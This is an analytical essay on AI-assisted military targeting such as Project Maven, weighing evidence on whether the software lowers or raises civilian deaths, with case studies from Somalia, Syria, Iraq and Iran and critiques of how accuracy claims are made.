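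Participants in the online experiment changed their answers almost as often when the machine seemed less human. They reversed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 percent with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. Most military software already resembles the text-box version.

Labels describing how well an adviser had been tested did influence the cadets. That influence could be useful if the labels are accurate. In the experiment the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets who relied on them gained nothing. A force that labels software "extensively tested" after trials in the desert could make its reviewers less careful when they use it in snow.

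Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put more weight on the reviewer's character and experience. They accept that a person who formally approves each step may lack the knowledge, time or mental capacity to intervene. But they argue that well-trained people notice things that no developer could list in advance. In their example, a program flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a reviewer watching the video sees that he has no weapon and stops there. They did not test this claim in an experiment, and the reviewer in their example has clear video and enough time. A reviewer who sees only the program's label couldn't make the same correction, however good his judgment.

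Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a resource that can run out. If they are right, a force should limit how many decisions one person makes in a shift and save the most careful reviewers for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The experiments with ten or twelve short rounds do not show how reviewers perform after hundreds of targets.

A force could test its own reviewers by mixing recommendations known to be wrong into their normal work, with a safeguard against anyone acting on them. If reviewers caught 10 out of 50, their real catch rate would probably be between about 11 and 33 percent. To test for errors of omission, the force could remove some warnings the software would normally show and count how often reviewers found the problem anyway. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, such as a school with an old military label, because a reviewer who catches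 every tractor marked as a tank might still approve a strike on the school.

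## Whether more accurate targeting lowers civilian deaths across a campaign

Better software and more careful reviewers can lower the share of strikes that go wrong. But civilian deaths in a war also depend on how many strikes there are, and software that makes targeting more accurate often makes it faster too. The basic sum is:

wrong strikes = strikes × error rate

In a hypothetical campaign, a force carries out 100 strikes and mistakes a civilian or civilian object for a military target in 10 of them, an error rate of 10 percent. New software then cuts the error rate to 4 percent but saves enough staff time for the force to carry out 500 strikes instead of 100, and 20 of those are wrong. With 500 strikes, the error rate would have to be below 2 percent for the force to make fewer than the original 10 wrong strikes.

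Strikes on correct targets also kill civilians. Adding those deaths gives:

civilian deaths = wrong strikes × civilians killed per wrong strike + correct strikes × civilians killed per correct strike

Suppose a wrong strike kills four civilians on average and a strike on a correct target kills one.

| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong strikes | 10 | 20 |
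| Civilians killed in wrong strikes | 40 | 80 |
| Civilians killed in correct strikes | 90 | 480 |
| All civilians killed | 130 | 560 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 1.3 | 1.12 |

The average strike killed fewer civilians, but total deaths more than quadrupled. If the force had used the same software and kept to 100 strikes, 112 civilians would have died instead of 130. So in this example, the software saves lives only if something limits the number of strikes.

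Striking when a target is easier to find might lower the error rate and still kill more civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism of 884 air operations. The study linked night and early-morning strikes to especially high civilian losses. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said a suspect may be easier to locate at home during those hours, when his children are there too.

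### The case that AI can spare civilians

Larry Lewis has spent years studying how American strikes kill civilians. He and a colleague drew on about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen for *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a paper for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. They argue that many of the civilian deaths came from mistakes that software could help people notice.

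Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. In about half of the incidents, however, troops had attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. A 2018 CNA paper describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. These were human mistakes, so a fair judgment of AI has to compare its mistakes with those people make.

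Even when the target was real, commanders mostly hadn't expected to harm civilians. Families were unseen inside buildings, or someone walked into the area just before the weapon landed. Drone operators often zoom in at the last moment, which makes it harder to notice a person approaching from the side.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose four alerts as a start:

- The software warns the crew when another person or vehicle enters the area around the target.
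- It compares the images behind the collateral damage estimate with new ones and points out changes, such as extra cars beside a house.
- It warns that the vehicle the crew is now following may not be the one they identified.
- It points out a red cross or another protected emblem that the crew may have missed.

In the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, American forces mistook an aid worker for a suicide bomber and killed him and members of his family. He had reportedly stopped at his organisation's office that day. Analysts check whether a suspect visits places linked to the enemy, but they have no similar process for visits that suggest he is a civilian. A program could have compared his stops with a list of aid offices, and another could have warned the crew about people entering the courtyard.

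In hindsight, it is easy to name an alert that would have helped in one case. Nobody knows how often the same alerts would have raised false alarms during other strikes, or whether this crew would have stopped. Of the four alerts, only emblem recognition had been tested in field experiments, by the Australian military.

The possible benefit is still large. Suppose 100 strikes harm civilians: 50 because of misidentification, 40 because nobody saw the civilians and 10 because a commander accepted the risk. If alerts prevent half of the strikes in the first two groups, 55 harmful strikes remain. But if the force used the time it saved to strike twice as often, there would be 110, more than without the alerts. The alerts would also prevent fewer deaths where commanders knowingly accept many of them, as Israeli orders in Gaza allowed them to.

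Forces in Afghanistan had some success without AI. Analysts there tracked the harm rate:

harm rate = strikes that harm civilians ÷ all strikes

After commanders changed their rules in response to the analysis, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, and the harm rate also fell where analysts could measure it. In January 2011, CNA's analysts noticed the rate rising for several types of operation and told headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rate came down again. But when forces stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, total harm rose, since troops had lost one of their only ways to warn people. A new AI alert meant to reduce harm could also increase it, so forces need to measure its effects after they introduce it.

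Palantir has shown tools that resemble some of these proposals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the company's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites. It always uses the global no-strike list, and the customer can add other sources, such as phone locations or photographs from aid groups. A separate program detects civilians in imagery, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection. The customer chooses the radius, the sources and the number of checks, so a force could complete the process by searching a small area against an old list. Palantir's engineers gave no figures on how many civilians the software finds or misses.

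Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help armed forces "improve their track record", provided that people remain accountable and the speed AI offers does not replace a thorough study of who is near the target. An anonymous Pentagon official was blunter about speed, saying that using it to one's advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians".

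Deptula, the retired Air Force general, welcomes the tools but doubts they would be used much in a war with China, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He says the main targets would be far from civilians. That may be true of a buried command post, but the official pointed out that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas.

Lewis and Ilachinski are unsure whether armed forces will adopt their proposals. They see no force that buys equipment mainly to protect civilians. Project Maven seems to fit this pattern. According to an Inside Story review of Manson's book, its team wanted better targeting mainly to save soldiers' lives and apparently gave little thought to civilian casualties.

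### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Somalia is one of the few places where civilian harm can be compared before and after a force began using AI. Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

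| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the rise in deaths per strike.

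The software may have had nothing to do with either increase, because the rules had changed first. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that before then, American forces could mostly target only members of the armed group al-Shabaab whom officials judged a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could target anyone they judged to be a member. They also no longer needed near certainty that they would harm no civilians, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes.

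Strikes increased soon after the rules changed, months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 14 American strikes in 2016, according to the Mail & Guardian. It counted 34 in 2017 after Trump's declaration, 47 in 2018 and 24 in the first two months of 2019, according to SpaceWar. That is about four a month both from April to December 2017 and in 2018, so on this count the software made no visible difference to the pace of strikes for a year after it arrived. Better software may have contributed to the jump to 12 a month in early 2019, but no public evidence links the two.

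The "before" period in this comparison therefore combines about 15 months when American forces worked under the old rules with about nine months when they worked under the new rules without Maven. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer, although the nine months would contain few strikes.

Analysts also disagree about which strikes were American. A UN analysis reported by Horn Diplomat described 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of them "US supported". Amnesty's totals for 2016 and 2017 add up to at least 49 US strikes, and Airwars counted 64 in a similar period. If other forces carried out some of those 64, the resulting deaths don't belong in a baseline for American strikes.

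New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) describes the same difficulty in later data. Airwars recorded 20 strikes in 2022 and 47 in 2023, but the number the United States acknowledged rose only from 13 to 15. Airwars had counted some operations as possibly American because Somali officials mentioned "international partners", who could have been Turkish. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, replied that broad criteria catch strikes that governments don't report and give investigators a starting point. That is a good reason to count broadly, but doing so makes comparisons between periods less reliable. The problem was probably smaller in 2018 and 2019, since Airwars' records for those years include at least as many acknowledged strikes as alleged ones.

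Estimates of civilian deaths differ even more. New America counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025*. Airwars' minimum estimate for just two of those years is 79. The US military has confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

The choice of years can reverse the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars figures of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 operations under Bush and Obama, and at least 134 in 276 operations under Trump. The minimum number of deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Someone could cite this fall to credit AI, just as Shabibi's headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that AI is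 to blame. Neither comparison isolates the effect of Maven.

Chance could also explain part of the change. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, the underlying risk could plausibly have been from about 8 to 25 percent. The later figure of just over 20 percent is within that range.

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Many of the 153 strikes in Somalia may not have used it, since special operators there disconnected the first version for a time, according to Kraus. The Intercept concedes it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases to draw firm conclusions, and it names the looser rules as another cause. So the Somalia data can't show that AI raised civilian deaths, nor do they support the claim that it lowered them. Asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war"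 but gave no figures.

### Two strikes linked to Maven

AI's role in individual strikes sometimes becomes public years later. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, recounts that during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that he lost his right arm in the attack and that two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

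If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and three civilians suffered as a result. A higher detection rate can raise civilian deaths in this way when nobody has time to learn who is in the vehicle. The alert could have protected the men if the commander had treated it as a warning that civilians might be nearby.

In February 2024 the United States bombed sites in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked about the use of AI in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command keeps no record of which strikes used AI,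 even its own analysts can't work out whether those strikes harm fewer civilians than others.

### The pace of strikes in Iran

The Somalia campaign was far smaller than the 2026 war in Iran. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. By the 32nd day, the Trump administration put the number of targets at 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. At that average of about 340 a day, American forces struck more targets in half a day than Airwars recorded in Somalia in two years. Brian Hudson gives a later total of 13,500 strikes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) and says Maven supported almost all of them.

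Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, credited the software with much of the speed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. If it is true and that person worked 80 hours, they spent an average of less than two and a half minutes on each target. Other staff had presumably built and reviewed the target files earlier, but the Minab case shows how old some of those files could be.

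None of these strike totals came with a count of civilian deaths. A civilian death toll for the whole war would combine American and Israeli strikes, and it would not show which deaths came from strikes on the wrong targets. The best-documented case is the school in Minab, where one strike killed more than 150 people.

Minab also shows that a low error rate does not guarantee few civilian deaths in a campaign of this size. If it had been the only wrong strike of the 13,500, the force would have chosen the right target more than 99.99 percent of the time. An error rate of 1 percent would have meant 135 wrong strikes. Most would probably have killed far fewer people than the Minab strike, but the total death toll could still have been large.

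### More lawful targets

Accurate software could add to civilian deaths even if it never chose an unlawful target. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, makes this argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Forces have always left many of them alone, sometimes out of mercy or caution and sometimes because they couldn't find or process them all. Software removes much of that practical limit, so forces come closer to doing all that the law allows.

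In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a force attacked all of them and each strike killed one civilian, civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250 a year even if every target was correctly identified. Each strike might still pass the proportionality test, because the test compares civilian harm with military advantage one attack at a time.

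Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, described such restraint to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was flying an F-16 over a convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held back because he judged that the bombs would also destroy nearby homes and that the convoy was not taking losses. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the attackers. Software could have confirmed only what he already knew about the buildings, that they were lawful targets.

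Restraint can also cause deaths. Deptula recalled that American forces passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules, and asked how many people died as a result. Nobody can know, since someone else might have taken over and fought the same war. But supporters of faster targeting can reasonably reply to Shereshevsky that a force that destroys an enemy's launchers in a week may prevent months of fighting.

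More targets lead to more strikes only if a shortage of targets was limiting strikes. According to Deptula, the main limit on decisions early in the war in Afghanistan was the need for a four-star general to approve every bomb. Software that produced more targets would not have removed that limit. The argument that more targets lead to more strikes fits Gaza much better, because the Israeli air force was running out of prepared targets when Gospel supplied more. Still, Israel might have kept bombing on poorer intelligence without the software. Shereshevsky treats this as an open question and says that his argument about restraint is theoretical.

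In his own experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. If officers behave the same way, their reluctance might slow a campaign at first, but a system that attaches a detailed file to every target could remove that reluctance.

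Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit, or allow strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. Either rule would limit civilian deaths from strikes on correct targets, which better identification does not prevent. Shereshevsky accepts that states would argue over what counts as high value. An enemy that knew the fixed limit could also keep enough civilians near each commander to make a strike presumptively illegal.

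### The data a sound comparison would need

Allied headquarters in Afghanistan tracked civilian harm in a spreadsheet that listed the date, time and place of each incident, the unit, the type of operation and the number of civilians harmed. A sound study of AI-assisted strikes could start with the same columns but include a row for every strike, even those that harmed nobody. It would also need columns for the AI tools staff used, the rules in force, the officer who approved the strike and the civilian harm planners expected.

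Investigators would also have to record whether civilians died because staff had misidentified the target, because nobody had seen the civilians, or because a commander had accepted the risk. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* makes much the same distinction. Without that distinction, a force couldn't tell whether a looser rule on accepted risk had offset the lives saved by better identification. Comparing expected deaths with actual ones would also help. Lewis and Ilachinski note that forces don't use the results of real strikes to correct the models behind their collateral damage estimates.

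Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because rules and battlefields also change. A better method is to give the software to some units a few months before others. Suppose the harm rate falls from 14 to 10 percent in units with the software and from 14 to 12 percent in similar units waiting for it. The software then probably accounts for 2 points of the 4-point drop, since the other units improved by 2 points without it.

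The study would need far more strikes than Somalia had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from one strike in seven to one in ten, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it. To detect a halving, to one in fourteen, they would need nearly 300 of each. The campaign in Iran was large enough, but if Maven supported almost every strike, there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison. Researchers could instead study one tool at a time, for example by switching on an alert about approaching civilians for half the crews.

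A study of whether more accurate targeting lowers civilian deaths across a campaign would also have to count the strikes that never happened. When an alert makes a crew hold fire, that strike doesn't appear in a list of completed strikes, so the list misses the alert's main benefit. The list also doesn't show which strikes the force attempted only because it had the software, so it can't be used to work out any civilian deaths the software added. A force could estimate both effects if it logged every target nomination, who or what made it, and why staff dropped it or went ahead. It should then publish total civilian deaths alongside the harm rate, because the harm rate counts a strike that kills one person the same as a strike that kills 150.

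## How accuracy claims can hide civilian harm

A force could publish every figure that such a study needs and still mislead people, because the figures depend on someone's decisions about which of the dead were civilians and which deaths to investigate. Critics of AI-assisted targeting often combine several complaints about this into one. Some of these complaints rest on documents and admissions, while others are inferences about why officials approve strikes.

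### Good aim at the wrong man

On 3 May 2023 an American strike in Syria meant for a senior al-Qaeda leader killed Lufti Hasan Masto. A year later U.S. Central Command admitted that its forces had misidentified the target and that Masto was a civilian (Cunningham, 2024, *U.S. Central Command finds 2023 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed civilian*). The weapon apparently hit the man its crew was aiming at, so a spokesman could truthfully have called the strike precise. The strike isn't known to have involved AI, but if software had helped choose Masto as the target, the weapon's hit rate would have been just as high.

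*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), by Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University, is a critique of Project Maven. It argues that officials who defend automated targeting confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that person or object was a legitimate target.

Suchman's title echoes Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of American nuclear missile guidance. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations, so accuracy meant hitting them. MacKenzie showed that even this accuracy was less certain than it sounded, because it depended on how engineers ran and interpreted their tests. Suchman argues that when armed groups do not wear uniforms, the hardest step is deciding who the enemy is, which a measure borrowed from missile guidance leaves out.

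When enemies don't wear uniforms, analysts need another way to identify them. Suchman discusses a 2013 article in which Letitia Long, then director of the US agency for maps and satellite images, quoted a contractor's view that enemies who look like friends can be recognized by their actions. A camera can't record the purpose of an action, so the software measures movement by detecting changes between video frames. It can therefore be very accurate about what moved and where, even though nobody has established that the person who moved was an enemy.

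Suchman finds the same gap in Maven's first training data, for which people labelled 150,000 images using 38 object categories. She asks what would make up the profile of an "ISIS pickup truck". A box with the right coordinates shows an analyst where the pickup is, but the link to ISIS has to come from another source.

Officials sometimes confuse aim with judgment, as she describes. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said one could argue that no earlier weapon had made it easier to tell an al-Qaeda terrorist from innocent civilians. His reason was that drones could strike a military objective precisely and with little collateral damage. A drone may well help identify people, since it can watch a house for hours, but its precise aim does not help with this.

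This confusion is documented, at least in public statements. Suchman also predicts that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problem, which seems too strong. The soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook girls with sickles for armed men had misjudged something visible, and a good alert might have corrected them. Her argument is much stronger when the question is whether someone belongs to a group or intends an attack, which no image can settle.

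### The van at Barisha

Shabibi's account implies that the vehicle Maven reportedly detected during the Baghdadi raid was a van. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was in it on the night of 26 October 2019 with two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He says they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home through Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound nearby. Helicopters attacked the van, killing the cousins and maiming Barakat.

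The Pentagon finished a confidential report on the case in June 2020, and NPR had to sue to obtain a redacted copy. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the attack from it. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just fought others. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then attacked when it kept going. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Earlier, troops had also fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says the men saw no such warning.

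The military classed all three men as "enemy combatants". Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, gave the reasons in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). The van had accelerated after the warning shots, he said, and the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands, which troops took as a sign of hostile intent. But the men hadn't opened fire, and the military found no evidence that they had weapons. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which can mean a vehicle is carrying munitions, but the reviewers couldn't establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended adding a short top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Centcom later found no record that anyone had written it.

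The reviewers seem to have asked whether the troops acted reasonably and then used the answer to decide who the men were. Dana Pittard, a retired American general, treated these as separate questions. He told NPR that the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an unknown van, but also that a driver who sees shots in the dark might just accelerate. If he is right, the incident should be recorded as an attack on three civilians by troops who reasonably feared them. Larry Lewis, the specialist in civilian harm, called it a misidentification.

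The classification affected the question of compensation, because Urban said a payment to the families was "not appropriate" when someone had shown hostile intent. Classing the dead as fighters can also inflate an accuracy figure. If a force records everyone it kills as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, its records will show that it nearly always chose its targets correctly. Software trained or tested on such records would count the force's mistakes as successes, though nothing suggests that anyone used the Barisha file this way.

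It is hard to say how often this happens. Thomas Gregory of the University of Auckland reviewed hundreds of incident reports about Iraqi civilians targeted by American forces. He told NPR that most were innocent and that soldiers had misread ordinary behaviour as hostile.

Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of drone strike deaths in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. It lists 52 of the 3,341 people killed as high-value targets, 190 as children, 534 as other civilians, and the remaining 2,565, or 77 percent, only as "other". Many of those 2,565 could have been ordinary fighters, so the true civilian share could be anywhere from 22 to 98 percent. Suchman sets this count against Brennan's claim, but it leaves too many people unidentified to confirm or refute the claim.

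The Barisha file documents one case in which the military called men fighters based only on their behaviour under fire. Any claim that the military does this as a general practice is an inference. Centcom eventually admitted that Masto was a civilian, which is evidence against a fixed rule.

### Claims rejected for lack of evidence

Centcom told NPR that it hadn't ordered a formal investigation of the attack at Barisha because it found the allegations "not credible". Its reviewers had questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful but apparently hadn't contacted Barakat, the only survivor. The Zomia Center, a group that helps victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the attack.

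The reviewers also objected that the published photographs had no metadata, the information stored in an image file about when and where someone took it. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, explains that this standard is difficult to meet because Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp automatically strip metadata from images. Researchers would have to find the photographer, who would need to still have the original file and be willing to send it, which is nearly impossible in a war zone.

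The objection may have been an isolated case. Airwars found no demand for metadata in 93 requests for information that the military sent it in 2016 and 2017, or in about 1,300 civilian harm reviews that the Pentagon had released to The New York Times. In 2020 the military asked Airwars about another allegation without mentioning metadata, and later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

The journalist Azmat Khan used those files for her 2021 New York Times investigation of American air strikes in the Middle East. She compared the military's reviews with what she found at bombed sites, and traced many civilian deaths to flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing. Most of the strikes came before Maven was widely used, so her work is evidence about targeting by people and how the military reviewed itself. In 2022, after the newspaper's reporting,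 the Pentagon released a plan to reduce civilian casualties and find new ways to pay victims.

Some allegations are false, and reviewers may be right to reject them. But a tally of confirmed harm counts a strike as harmless whenever reviewers reject the allegation. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes kill civilians. If families or monitors report 12 of those 20 strikes and reviewers accept four of the reports, the official harm rate is 4 percent, but the true rate is 20 percent.

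The Pentagon's latest annual report on civilian casualties, from August 2026, is better than this example but still has large gaps. In it, the Pentagon accepts that three American attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed 5, 80 and 68 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. The Pentagon acknowledged about a tenth of the incidents, but the 153 deaths it accepted equal about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum. For the smallest attack, the Pentagon's figure was higher than Airwars'.

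Airwars had referred all three attacks to the military, so what the Pentagon acknowledges may depend partly on what outsiders report to it. The group notes that the United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes such figures. A force that publishes nothing can look more accurate simply because nobody can point to its mistakes.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old studying for a diploma in construction. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, he heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home on a quiet street in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. An American missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His family took two days to gather his remains, which his brother Anmar, a nurse at the local hospital, identified.

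The United States was retaliating for a drone attack that had killed three of its troops at a base in Jordan. Centcom said its forces had hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with over 125 precision munitions, according to *Iraqi PMF official killed in US strikes* (Dri, 2024). Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, credited Maven with a role in the strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg later that month. Airwars describes her statement as the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes.

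The military admitted the death in stages. In December 2024 it accepted that two civilians had probably died in the night's attacks, but did not say whether they died in al-Qaim or in a separate incident in Syria, according to Airwars. In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family. The letter named him but did not explain how he had died. That July, a Pentagon report confirmed that a strike had killed one man and that officials had contacted his family. Anmar says the family received no compensation from the United States.

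In 2026, when reporters asked about AI, Centcom gave answers that were hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said that the military had investigated comprehensively and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", but then said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

Both answers could be honest if the investigators had never checked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm reviews and found that they assess whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology used to select the target. If the investigation of al-Rawi's death was similar, its lack of any sign of AI is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

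In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concludes that the military isn't keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike. That is a reasonable inference, but the only documented fact is Centcom's statement that it cannot tell, and the records might exist somewhere the spokesperson couldn't search. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven is classified, which suggests that somebody may have counted them.

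Al-Rawi's death is not evidence that the software made a mistake. Centcom said it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate. He may have walked into the street after staff completed the estimate, in which case he might have died even if every step had followed procedure. It also isn't publicly clear whether the parked car was the intended target. Airwars ended its headline with a question mark, and the evidence supports that caution.

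Without records of AI's role in each strike, a force can credit AI when a night of strikes looks successful and decline to discuss its role when one of them kills a student. The lack of records also weakens the original claim. If Centcom can't tell whether Maven helped choose the target in al-Qaim, outsiders can't check how much it helped with the other targets.

Better records should be feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. Staff could copy that notice into each strike file, along with what the software displayed. In the Barisha case, such a file would show whether Maven had only marked a vehicle or had also labelled it in a way that made it look hostile.

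The same question arose after the Minab school strike, when more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March 2026 whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Military Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", as quoted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). That statement leaves open whether software proposed the target. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI.

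### What a reputation for precision permits

Precise weapons may also lead commanders to approve strikes they would otherwise refuse. Suppose a commander has ten targets in a crowded town and rejects any strike that staff expect to kill more than one civilian. Unguided bombs would kill about ten civilians per target, so the commander refuses every strike and no civilians die. Guided bombs would kill an average of one civilian for every two targets, so the commander approves all ten strikes and about five civilians die. But if the commander would otherwise have hit all ten targets with unguided bombs, guided bombs save about 95 lives.

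The international relations scholar Maja Zehfuss argued in 2011 that once a force is able to avoid civilian deaths, it comes under pressure to do so. Owning precise weapons can then look like proof that the force fights ethically, which draws attention away from the people those weapons still kill. *This changes things*, an article about children and targeting, adds that the idea of "collateral damage" helps sustain the belief in precision. If people regard each child's death as an unfortunate exception, they don't treat the deaths as evidence against the claim that the war is precise.

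In a later essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, Suchman argues that portraying military force as rational and controllable helps justify billions of dollars of spending on algorithmic warfare.

All of this is inferred from how officials and the public talk about war. To document it, researchers would need cases where a commander refused a strike with an imprecise weapon but later approved a similar one because a precise weapon was available or because software made the target seem more certain. No such set of cases seems to be public. The parked car in al-Qaim is a plausible example, since few commanders would drop an unguided bomb on a quiet residential street. Gaza fits the argument poorly because the Israeli army reportedly used unguided bombs on low-ranking targets and accepted many civilian deaths in advance.

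### Replies in defence of precision

An accuracy claim can be true even if people misuse it. If half of a force's bombs land within 5 metres of the aim point, that figure is still true when the force misidentifies a target. Suchman can accept this because she objects to what audiences conclude from such figures. Critics can therefore ask a force to publish how often it chose the right target and who died, but they have no reason to ask it to stop measuring its aim.

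Defenders also point out that precise weapons have replaced cruder ones. This argument is strong for the night al-Rawi died. Three American troops had been killed, and some retaliation was very likely. Al-Qaim's hospital received three dead and 25 injured, according to Dri, and unguided bombs on the same targets would probably have killed more people. The argument is much weaker when a force strikes only because it has precise weapons, since the alternative would have been no strike.

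A force that invests in precision is partly doing what the law requires, because the rule of precautions covers the choice of weapons. Concern about civilian deaths has also given lawyers more influence over targeting, and in some coalitions certain officers can veto a strike if they consider the risk to civilians too high. A reputation for precision can hide harm to civilians, but it can also protect them if it leads the public to expect such checks.

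But the same rule covers checking that the target is military. The weapon that killed Masto may have been a careful choice for a strike on one man, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether staff had done enough to find out who he was.

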